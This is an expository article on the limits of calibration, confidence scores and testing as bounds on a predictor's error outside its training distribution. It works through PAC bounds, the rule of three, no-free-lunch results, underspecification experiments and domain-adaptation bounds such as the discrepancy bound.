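# Limits of calibration and confidence as bounds on worst-case error outside the training distribution

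## Background: training data, unfamiliar inputs and kinds of guarantee

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and returns an answer. A training algorithm builds the predictor from labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their correct answers. Many predictors also give each answer a confidence, a number intended as the probability that the answer is right. A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. Engineers use calibration, confidence and several related checks to decide when to rely on a predictor. One question in learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, is whether such checks can limit the worst error on inputs unlike the training examples. They mostly cannot, unless one assumes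 something about the rule that the predictor is supposed to learn.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that sorts lung scans into normal and abnormal. If the system was trained on scans made before 2019, it may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes. The paper cites work from 2020 that found noticeable signs of COVID in many scans, but the training data contained no example that linked those signs to the label "abnormal". The system could have scored perfectly on a test using older scans held back from training and still failed in 2020.

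### Terms

The target function f is the rule that assigns the correct answer to each input. For the lung scans, f returns "abnormal" exactly when the lungs in the image are abnormal. The training inputs come from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution (hospital scans before 2019), and the inputs the model receives in use come from the test distribution Q (hospital scans in 2020). The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For example, the support of a die roll is the numbers one to six. A scan of COVID-damaged lungs lies outside the support of P.

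An out-of-distribution input is one that P never or almost never produces. Many practical cases are of the "almost never" kind, since a group can be present in the training data but too rare to have much effect on the predictor. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial gender classifiers were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, likely because the developers had trained them on light-skinned ones.

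Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while f stays the same. For example, under U.S. law, whether an image is illegal depends only on the image, so spammers who invent new kinds of image change the inputs to an illegal-image detector but not f. If the legislature rewrote the law, f would change, and the old labels might be wrong even for old images. Covariate shift is the milder problem, and the limits discussed below apply even to it.

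### The ordinary guarantee

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the standard theory with a newcomer to a Pacific island who must learn to tell tasty papayas from bad ones by colour and softness. The newcomer tastes a sample, notes the results and settles on a rule h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a papaya drawn at random from the same distribution:

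err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from P.

Error in this sense is an average over inputs, so misclassifying a papaya that turns up once in a million adds one millionth to it, however serious the consequences.

Low error on the sample does not guarantee that this average is small. A rule that memorises every papaya tasted and answers "not tasty" for all others makes no mistake on the sample, but if half the papayas on the island are tasty, its error is one half. To exclude such rules, the theory fixes in advance a hypothesis class, the set of functions that the training algorithm searches. For papayas, the class might contain every rectangle in the colour–softness plane, meaning every rule of the form "tasty if the colour lies between these two values and the softness between those two". A problem is realizable if f belongs to the class, which here means that some rectangle labels every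 papaya correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that real problems often meet this condition, since two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different.

For a finite class H in a realizable problem, the guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε, and so labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions. The chance that any of them survives all m examples is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), and this falls to δ or below once

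m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

With that many examples, any function in H that fits the whole sample has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If H contains a million functions, 1,682 examples are enough for an error of at most 1% with probability 95%. The textbook also mentions the much larger class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10⁹ bits can implement. For the same error and probability, the formula gives roughly 70 billion examples.

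Theorists call this result "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to the parameter δ, the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. For example, if 70% of the papayas on an island are tasty, someone who tastes five has about a 1 in 400 chance of finding all five bad. "Approximately" refers to the parameter ε, the share of future inputs that the rule may still get wrong even after a representative sample, because a finite sample misses fine detail.

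Infinite classes need a different measure of size, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold rules on a line, "1 if x is below a, otherwise 0", have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in these cases, but not in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a family of sine-based rules with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and after n examples the error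 is then of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee holds for every distribution P, even if P is unknown. But the same P must supply both the training examples and the inputs on which the error is measured. If err_P(h) is at most ε, the inputs that h gets wrong have total probability at most ε under P, but a different distribution Q may put most or all of its probability on those inputs. The guarantee doesn't limit errors outside the support of P. The COVID scans have probability zero under the older distribution, so a system could misread every one without increasing err_P.

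### The rule of three

Most developers test the finished predictor on fresh examples and count failures instead of computing PAC bounds. If n tests produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Cook (2010) derives this rule in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. If each test fails independently with probability p, the probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

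For 3,000 clean tests the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, a random draw of 3,000 tests would be clean less than one time in twenty. (Statisticians call this "confidence", but it is unrelated to the number a predictor attaches to its answer.) The calculation is the PAC argument for a class with only one function, since setting |H| = 1 and δ = 0.05 in the formula above gives m ≥ 3/ε. It works only if the developers chose the predictor before drawing the test examples. If they tried many versions on the same tests and kept one that passed, |H| is no longer 1 and the bound is weaker.

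Doctors know the rule well, and they know how easily people read too much into a record without failures. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, quotes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, and warns against assuming a technique is safe because no complication has occurred yet. A failure rate just under 0.1% still means nearly 1,000 failures in a million uses. A developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. Testing can also miss rare kinds of input altogether. If one kind makes up one input in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 inputs has a 97% chance of including none of that kind.

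All this assumes that test and use share a distribution, which may not hold in clinical trials either. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes volunteer bias, in which people who are more health-conscious or have more advanced disease may be more likely to enrol, so the participants may not represent the patients who later take the drug. If 3,000 volunteers take a drug without harm, that result bounds the rate of harm only among people like them. Similarly, 3,000 correct readings of scans from 2018 bound the error rate only on scans from that year. More scans from 2018 would tighten the bound but not extend it to 2020.

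### Four kinds of guarantee

When people call a predictor "reliable" or "right 99% of the time", they may mean any of four things, which differ in what the percentage averages over.

The guarantees described so far are average-case guarantees. They have the form err_P(h) ≤ ε, which means the predictor is right on most inputs drawn from a stated distribution P. PAC bounds and the rule of three both give guarantees of this kind.

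Under a worst-case guarantee, h(x) = f(x) for every input x or, where answers are numbers, the error is at most ε for every x. The guarantee doesn't depend on a distribution, so it still holds after a shift from P to Q. Testing every input could establish it for a small digital circuit, but this is impractical for a system that reads images. There are more than 10^157,000 possible greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, raises the same problem for current methods of estimating the probability of rare disasters. These methods look for inputs that trigger a disaster, but the input space may be too large to search thoroughly.

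For a predictor that must always answer, guaranteeing a low average error under every possible test distribution is the same as giving a worst-case guarantee. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, an adversary who finds a single input that the predictor gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. The test distribution then contains only that input, and the average error is 100%.

A long-run guarantee applies to a predictor that receives inputs in sequence and learns from feedback as it goes. It usually bounds regret, the total loss over T rounds minus the loss of some good comparison predictor. A typical bound grows like √T. If each mistake adds one unit of loss, that allows about 100 more mistakes than the comparison predictor makes over 10,000 rounds and about 1,000 more over a million, so the excess per round shrinks from 1% to 0.1%. Such bounds can hold even when the inputs keep changing,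 which makes them attractive under covariate shift. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, relies on this in *Low stakes alignment*. He argues that when the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but continued retraining lets it adapt, and the harm done in the meantime is small provided that no single decision matters much. He concedes that the proof needs convex losses and that he has only a heuristic argument for neural networks.

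A bound on total mistakes does not limit when they happen. Christiano discusses this in *Handling adversarial errors*, a page on Arbital (a former wiki with many pages on AI alignment), and adds two practical warnings. First, if developers train a system for a month and then release a frozen copy, the copy receives no more corrections and the long-run guarantee no longer applies. Second, the bound counts only mistakes that receive feedback. If people review a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

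Finally, in a coin-flip guarantee, the randomness comes from the predictor. For each fixed input x, the predictor makes random choices and answers correctly with probability at least 1 − δ over those choices. Suppose a program must decide whether a list of a million binary digits contains mostly ones or mostly zeros, given that at least 60% of the digits are the same. It reads 500 positions picked at random and reports the majority. For every such list, the probability of a wrong answer is below 1 in 20,000. This is true even if an opponent with full knowledge of the program wrote the list, provided the opponent wrote it before the random positions were picked. Because the guarantee holds for each input separately, it still holds under any change of test distribution.

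The δ of PAC learning looks similar, but it bounds the chance of drawing a misleading training sample. After training, the predictor is fixed, so running it again on the same input returns the same answer, right or wrong. With a coin-flip guarantee, a user can run the program several times with fresh random choices and take the majority answer, which quickly reduces the chance of error. However, this guarantee depends on access to the input. The program with the list can read any digit correctly, while a predictor facing an unfamiliar scan has no such access to f, and coin flips give it no information about the correct label.

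The differences between kinds of guarantee matter most where one wrong answer can be catastrophic. Christiano's regret bound has the form ρk√T, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining, so the bound doesn't rule out total loss if a single decision can cause it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that online training gives only an average-case regret bound, under which single errors can still occur. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* calls for predictors that either answer reliably or indicate when they might be wrong.

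## Why training data cannot settle the answer outside its support

Suppose every training input is a number between 0 and 1, and every label is 0. Many target functions fit these data. One is f₀, which returns 0 for every number from 0 to 2. Another is f₁, which returns 0 for inputs up to 1 and returns 1 for larger inputs. The two functions differ at x₀ = 1.5, which is outside the support of the training distribution P. Neither more training examples nor a held-out test set drawn from P can help choose between them, because every label would be 0 under either function.

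### The two-function argument

A learner here means any procedure that takes the labelled sample, a new input and perhaps some random numbers, and returns an answer. It may be a neural network, a group of networks or a person with a pencil, and it may use unlimited computing time. Since f₀ and f₁ agree on [0,1], the sample has the same distribution whichever of them is the target. The learner's answers therefore have the same distribution too. Let p be the probability that it answers 1 at x₀, taken over the draw of the sample and over its own random numbers. If the target is f₀, the learner errs at x₀ with probability p. If the target is f₁, it errs with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so

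max(p, 1 − p) ≥ 1/2.

A learner that ignores the data and flips a coin has an error probability of exactly 1/2 at x₀ under both functions, so no learner has a lower worst-case error there.

Randomising cannot improve on this, since p already includes the learner's random choices. Unlike the program that sampled digits from a list, the learner cannot look up anything that depends on the target's value at x₀. Unlabelled test inputs don't help either, because they look the same under f₀ and f₁.

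The lower bound on worst-case error rises with the number of possible labels. Take k target functions that agree on [0,1] and give k different labels at x₀. The learner's probabilities of choosing each label sum to 1, so at least one label has probability 1/k or less. If the target is the function with that label, the learner errs with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For a classifier with 1,000 labels, this bound is 99.9%.

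If answers can be any real number, the worst-case error has no finite bound. Two targets can agree on the training data but have the values M and −M at x₀. Any answer a satisfies |a − M| + |a + M| ≥ 2M, so the expected error is at least M under one of the two targets, and M can be arbitrarily large. If answers must lie between 0 and 1, a learner can keep its error to 1/2 or less by always answering 1/2, but that bound comes from the limited range of answers, not from the data.

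### The same argument for stated confidence

A weaker requirement allows the learner to be wrong at x₀, but not confidently wrong. The learner is confident if it assigns its answer at least 99% confidence, and c is the probability that it is confident at x₀. Like p, c is the same under f₀ and f₁. It equals a + b, where a is the probability that the learner is confident and answers 0, and b is the probability that it is confident and answers 1. The learner is confidently wrong with probability b under f₀ and a under f₁. Since a + b = c, this probability is at least c/2 under at least one of the two functions.

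If the chance of a confident error at x₀ must be below 1% under both targets, the learner can be confident there less than 2% of the time. With k labels, the chance of a confident error is at least c(1 − 1/k) under at least one of the k targets, where c is the chance that the learner is confident at x₀. This bound is close to c when k is large.

The derivation does not depend on the 99% threshold or on how the confidence is produced. The confidence could be a network's own output, the share of votes in a group of networks, or a formula based on the distance to the nearest training example. A learner can use this distance to detect that 1.5 lies outside the range of the training data and lower its confidence there. This makes c smaller, and in the extreme case the learner abstains on all such inputs. But the distance gives no information about whether the label at 1.5 is 0 or 1. No score computed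 from the data can be high at x₀ and also reliable under both targets.

### Rare inputs inside the support

An input can lie inside the support and still be undetermined, if it is rare enough. Consider a region of inputs with probability 1/10,000 under P. The probability that 10,000 training examples all miss it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−1) ≈ 37%.

If two targets differ only in this region, the two-function argument applies whenever the sample contains no inputs from that region. For an input in the region, the learner's error probabilities under the two targets therefore sum to at least 37%, so under at least one of them it errs with probability at least 18%.

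Such an error hardly affects the average. But real data may contain many rare regions. If there are 1,000 of this size, they together receive 10% of all inputs, and a sample of 10,000 misses about 370 of them, which receive 3.7% of future inputs. A learner that guesses in the missed regions and is right everywhere else has an average error below 2%, even though it has no information about the regions it missed.

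### No free lunch

The two-function argument compares two target functions, while the best-known result of this kind averages over all of them. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) uses off-training-set error, which counts mistakes only on inputs absent from the training set. If every target function is equally likely and every mistake counts equally, all learners have the same expected off-training-set error, which is 50% when there are two labels.

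Suppose there are five possible inputs with binary labels, and the training set covers three of them. The other two can have the labels 00, 01, 10 or 11. If a learner answers 00, its error rates on these two inputs are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which average 1/2. Any other pair of answers gives the same four error rates in a different order. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, one can also choose the remaining labels to give a learned classifier essentially any error rate. Its error on those inputs is zero if the true labels match its predictions and 100% if they are all the opposite.

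The theorem also applies to the methods engineers use to choose between learners. Cross-validation repeatedly holds back part of the data and prefers the algorithm with the lowest error on the part held back. Wolpert (1995) compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which prefers the algorithm with the highest error. Loosely speaking, anti-cross-validation gives the lower off-training-set error on as many targets as cross-validation does. Wolpert noted that this tie depends on how mistakes are scored. Under squared error, for example, always answering 1/2 gives an error of 1/4 per input, while answering 0 or 1 gives 1/2 on average. That advantage comes from hedging rather than from learning from the sample.

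Wolpert also showed that low training error, a small VC dimension and a large training set do not together imply that off-training-set error is probably small. This is consistent with the PAC guarantee because the two results concern different probabilities. The PAC guarantee limits how often a function fits the sample and still has a high error. Suppose the hypothesis class contains a single function, the labels are coin flips, and there are 20 examples. The function fits all 20 in only about one in a million samples, so a misleading fit is rare. But when it does fit, its error on the remaining inputs is still 50%.

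Leaving out the training inputs is unusual in ordinary machine learning, where test inputs come from the same distribution and may repeat or closely resemble the training inputs. Wolpert's later essay *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that the aim was to avoid measuring the learner's ability to reproduce its training set, which is usually not of interest and can make results misleading. The exclusion does not affect inputs outside the support of P, since they cannot occur in the training set.

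### The objection that real targets are simple

Hardly anyone believes that all target functions are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that the theorem is irrelevant to practice because it assumes they are. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. For almost every random string of labels, that program is about as long as the string itself. The chance that it is at least 100 bits shorter is at most 1 in 2^99. An average over all targets is therefore almost entirely over targets without any pattern, on which learning is impossible.

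Goldblum and colleagues, however, used trained networks to compress the labels of real image collections and of tables from unrelated fields. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels were far shorter than a direct listing. The researchers also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to a number sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to produce it got longer. Untrained copies of the older model GPT-2, with random weights, also gave simple sequences higher probability. In another experiment, they arranged tables, such as records of airline delays, as if they were images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted the labels well even though the tables had no spatial structure.

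This is good evidence against the averaged claim. If real targets tend to be simple and networks tend to learn simple functions, networks can do much better than 50% on inputs they have not seen, and in practice they do. The two-function argument still holds, because it assumes nothing about how likely the targets are and requires only that both functions remain possible. Both can also be simple, since f₁ needs only a slightly longer program than f₀ to specify the boundary at 1.

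Suppose f₀ and f₁ are the only two candidates, the difference is 10 bits, and each extra bit halves a target's prior probability. Then f₀ is 1,024 times as likely as f₁, and a learner that always answers 0 at x₀ errs with probability of about 0.1%. But this is an average over targets, and it depends on the assumed prior. If the target is f₁, the learner is wrong at x₀ every time. In practice, the simpler function may be the wrong one. For the lung scans, a rule that covers only the abnormalities known before 2019 may well be simpler than one that also covers those caused by COVID-19.

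The formal guarantee that Goldblum and colleagues derive from simplicity is also an average under P. If a program of K bits can describe the predictor h, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples,

err_P(h) ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With a million examples, δ = 0.05 and a predictor that compresses to 10,000 bits, the last term is about 6%. Both errors in the formula refer to the training distribution. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the existence of hard learning problems, the subject of the no-free-lunch theorems, from a model's failure on out-of-distribution inputs.

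### Networks that match on held-out data and differ elsewhere

The preference for simple functions might still be strong enough in practice to single out one function, so that training always leads to the same behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training the same system many times and changing only arbitrary details, usually the random seed that sets the starting weights. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data.

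D'Amour and colleagues begin with a model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. In their simulations, the predicted peak depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the fitting started, and some predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

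For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on artificially degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

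| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on degraded images. Copies with similar accuracy can also behave differently. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

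A more familiar explanation for the drop in average accuracy is that networks sometimes rely on a feature that is useful only in training, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. A network that relies on the marks will do worse without them, but one would then expect every copy to have the same fault. Differences between copies indicate that the training data did not determine which solution each copy learned.

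D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration curves on the four camera types used in training, but markedly different curves on the new type. A developer who checked calibration only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer one copy to the other.

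Text models varied in a similar way. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies' ratings all correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The copies differed much more in how closely their association of professions with men or women followed U.S. employment statistics, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

These systems date from 2020, and copies of later systems may differ more or less. The tests also cover only a few shifts that the researchers chose, so they don't measure worst-case error. They do provide real examples of the situation in the two-function argument, since ordinary training produced networks that had indistinguishable performance on held-out data but behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs.

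### Plausible conditions that are still too weak

If the data cannot decide between f₀ and f₁, an assumption has to. Several natural assumptions turn out to be too weak. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner that receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the test distribution Q. They examine three conditions:

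- Covariate shift: the target function is the same in training and in use.
- Small joint error: some single function in the hypothesis class has a low error on both distributions.
- Small discrepancy: any two functions in the class disagree about as often on test inputs as on training inputs.

Covariate shift combined with either small joint error or small discrepancy does not guarantee success. In each case, there are P and Q such that, for every learner and every sample size, some target function satisfies both conditions but the learner's test error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Small joint error and small discrepancy together are sufficient, with or without covariate shift.

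To construct a case with covariate shift and small discrepancy, let P choose uniformly among the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, all labelled 0, and let Q choose uniformly among the even numbers from 2 to 2,000. The hypothesis class contains the threshold rules, which answer 1 below some number t and 0 from t upwards. Two threshold rules disagree exactly on the numbers between their thresholds. In any run of consecutive numbers, the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so the rates of disagreement under P and Q differ by at most 1/1,000. The discrepancy is therefore small, and using more numbers can make it arbitrarily small.

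Suppose two targets both return 0 on odd numbers, but on even numbers one returns 0 and the other returns 1. Covariate shift holds for both, since each target is the same function in training and in use. The learner receives the same data under either target, odd numbers labeled 0 and even numbers without labels. If it answers 1 on a share s of the even numbers, its test error is s under the first target and 1 − s under the second, so at least one of these errors is 1/2 or more.

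This example does not assume that the joint error is small. Under the all-zero target, the rule that always answers 0 is correct on both distributions. Under the alternating target, a threshold rule that classifies more even numbers correctly also misclassifies more odd ones, and the sum of its errors on the two distributions is always at least 1. If the learner could assume a small joint error, it could rule out the alternating target. But the joint error depends on the test labels, which the learner does not have.

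To show that covariate shift and small joint error are not enough, Ben-David and colleagues confine the test inputs to a narrow interval. Let P spread its inputs evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 up to 0.97 and the label 0 from there to 0.99. Above 0.99, P produces only the odd points of a fine grid, all labeled 1, and Q produces only the even points, whose labels may be all 1 or all 0. If they are all 1, the rule that always answers 1 has a training error of 2% and a test error of zero. If they are all 0, the rule with its threshold at 0.97 has a training error of 1% and a test error of zero. The joint error is at most 2% in either case, but again the learner cannot tell which case it is in.

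Giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the test inputs is a common remedy, but it also fails in this example. A learner that does this concentrates on the points above 0.99 and answers 1, while a learner that weights all examples equally chooses the threshold at 0.97 and answers 0. Depending on which case holds, one of them is completely right and the other completely wrong.

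Both constructions still work if P gives each of the missing test points a very small probability instead of zero, as Ben-David and colleagues note. For any fixed sample size, these probabilities can be made small enough that the training data will almost certainly miss those points, as with the rare regions above. Even assumptions strong enough to make learning possible can require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assumed a very close relation between the two distributions and a test task that is realizable in a small class, but the number of samples needed still grew without limit as the set of possible inputs grew.

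Training a network so that its internal representation of the inputs looks the same for P and Q does not guarantee a small error on Q. The odd and even numbers already look almost the same to every pair of threshold rules, and that did not help. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which many such methods minimize their training objective but the test error is arbitrarily bad. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al.) proves that when label frequencies differ between training and use, there is a trade-off between matching the representations and keeping the joint error small.

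Most of the error bounds in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain a term that one cannot estimate from the available data. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) examines one such term, the average difference between the labelling rules in training and in use. Outside the support of P, the training rule can take any value without contradicting the training distribution, so the average over test inputs is arbitrary too. Chen and Xia replace this term with a comparison of labels at pairs of nearby training and test inputs, assuming that the predictor's answers and the loss change only gradually. They can estimate the resulting bound, but only with labelled examples from the test distribution, which the learner in the two-function argument lacks.

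## Assumptions that carry an error bound beyond the training data

The functions f₀ and f₁ both return 0 for inputs from 0 to 1 but disagree at 1.5. Anyone who knows that the target is a straight line can reject f₁, because it jumps at 1. Two labelled examples then determine the target at every input, however far from the training data. Weaker assumptions rule out fewer functions and so give looser bounds. Training data can sometimes disprove such an assumption but cannot prove that it holds outside the support of P.

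### A target of known form

A linear function of d variables has the form f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. If the labels contain no noise, each example gives an equation in the d unknown weights, and examples at d linearly independent inputs (none is a weighted sum of the others) determine the weights exactly. For example, if f(1, 1) = 5 and f(1, 2) = 8, subtracting gives w₂ = 3, so w₁ = 2. Then f(100, −40) = 80, although (100, −40) is far from both training inputs. The worst-case error over all inputs is guaranteed to be zero.

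A learner can check whether the input variables are independent without using the labels. If the second variable always equals the first in training, the labels determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, so the target is undetermined wherever the two variables differ. The epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues had a similar problem because early case counts determined only the difference between two unknowns.

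Linearity is harder to check. A linear function can fit any d linearly independent examples, so detecting a violation takes at least d + 1. Further examples test linearity only where their inputs lie. If a function is straight from 0 to 1 and bends at 1, examples with inputs between 0 and 1 cannot reveal the bend.

The guarantee also depends heavily on noise-free labels. Suppose a line a + bx is fitted to two training points, at x = 0 and x = 1, and each label can be wrong by up to 0.1. The fitted line is off by at most 0.1 between those points, but at x = 100 it can be off by 0.1 × (99 + 100) = 19.9.

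### Smoothness

Often nobody knows the form of the target, but it may be reasonable to assume that it changes gradually. Suppose it changes by at most L per unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

If the target function is Lipschitz with constant L, its value at distance r from a labelled example is within Lr of that example's label. For instance, if L = 2 and an example 3 units away has the label 10, the value is between 4 and 16. A second example, 1 unit away with the label 15, narrows this range to between 13 and 16. The bound holds for each input separately and loosens steadily with distance from the data.

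The corresponding assumption for classification is a gap between classes. If inputs with different labels are always at least m apart, each example determines the label of every input less than m away. The function f₁ breaks this assumption for every m, because inputs just below and just above 1 have different labels.

A proposed L is too small if the labels of two training examples differ by more than L times the distance between them. The steepest slope in the data is therefore a lower limit for L, but the data provide no upper limit. Under both f₀ and f₁, the steepest slope between training examples is zero.

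There is also an average version. Pair the test inputs with training inputs so that the average distance between partners, W, is as small as possible. Let L_h be the most that the predictor h changes per unit of distance, and measure error as the average absolute difference from the target. Going from a test input to its partner changes the prediction by at most L_h times the distance and the target by at most L times the distance, so

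err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + (L_h + L)W.

Chen and Xia's bound replaces LW with the measured difference between the partners' labels, so it needs no assumed value for L. They tested it on about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, using data from a competition to predict how mutations change the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a small network on the largest family and computed the bound for each of the other 179. Most of the actual errors were slightly below the bounds. Since the calculation used the new families' labels, this is good evidence that the bound can explain a failure afterwards, but not that it can predict one.

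W is also hard to estimate when inputs have many features. With N samples and d features, the usual estimate is too large, and the excess shrinks only like N^(−1/d). For the 20 features in the enzyme test, halving the excess would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many samples. Chen and Xia correct for the excess by measuring the distance between two halves of the same sample, which should be zero. Their corrected estimate was accurate in simulations even with about 70 or more features.

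### A bounded density ratio

Another approach makes no assumption about the shape of the target and instead limits how much the inputs can change. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x in training and in use, and suppose that q(x) ≤ B · p(x) for every x. If the target is the same function in both, then

err_Q(h) = sum of q(x) over the inputs h gets wrong ≤ B × (sum of p(x) over the same inputs) = B · err_P(h).

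Suppose no input is more than B times likelier in use, under distribution Q, than in training, under distribution P. If the error rate under P is 0.1% and B is 50, the error rate under Q is at most 5%. It reaches 5% if all the mistakes fall on inputs that are 50 times likelier in use than in training. If B is 1,000, the bound is 100%, which every error rate satisfies. If Q can produce inputs that P cannot, no finite B is valid. The assumption can therefore cover a group of patients who were rare in the training data and are common in use, but not a disease that was absent from the training data. Even where the assumption applies, it bounds the average error over Q and does not limit the error on any particular input.

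Unlabelled inputs from both distributions can show that a value of B is too small. Suppose 1% of test inputs are of a certain kind, and a sample of 10,000 training inputs contains none of that kind. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that the kind has a probability below 0.03% under P. The ratio of its test probability to its training probability is therefore probably above 33, which is enough to reject B = 20. But the ratio could be 50, 5,000 or infinite, and a finite sample cannot rule out the larger values.

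### The domain-adaptation bound

The density ratio compares P and Q input by input, which can be stricter than necessary. If the training inputs are the odd numbers and the test inputs are the even numbers, no finite B bounds the ratio, yet any two threshold rules disagree about equally often on both sets. The standard bound in domain adaptation, the study of learning under such shifts, compares the distributions only by how often pairs of rules disagree on each.

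Write dis_P(g, g′) for the probability that two functions g and g′ give different answers on an input from P, and dis_Q(g, g′) for the same probability under Q. The bound uses two quantities that depend on the hypothesis class H:

- The discrepancy, disc, is the largest difference between dis_Q(g, g′) and dis_P(g, g′) over all pairs g, g′ in H.
- The joint error, λ, is the smallest value of err_P(g) + err_Q(g) over all g in H. Call the function that achieves it g*.

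If h is wrong on an input, then either h disagrees with g* there or g* is wrong there. For any h in H, this gives

err_Q(h) ≤ dis_Q(h, g*) + err_Q(g*).

Moving from Q to P changes the disagreement between h and g* by at most disc, so

err_Q(h) ≤ dis_P(h, g*) + disc + err_Q(g*).

Finally, h and g* can disagree on a training input only if at least one of them is wrong, so dis_P(h, g*) ≤ err_P(h) + err_P(g*). Collecting the two errors of g* into λ gives

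err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + λ + disc.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses the same steps in both directions to show that training and test error differ by at most λ + disc. The proof does not assume covariate shift. If the labelling rule changes between training and use, err_Q is measured against the new rule and λ accounts for the change.

For example, let P be uniform from 0 to 100 and Q uniform from 10 to 110. H again contains the threshold rules. The true label is 1 below 50, 0 from 50 to 100, 1 from 100 to 104, and 0 above 104. The learner has chosen the threshold 48, so its training error is 2%.

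The interval between thresholds at 0 and 10 contains 10% of P and none of Q, and no other interval has a larger difference, so disc is 10%. The best single rule for both distributions, with its threshold at 50, makes no mistakes in training and is wrong on 4% of test inputs, so λ is 4%. The bound is 2% + 4% + 10% = 16%, and the actual test error is 6%.

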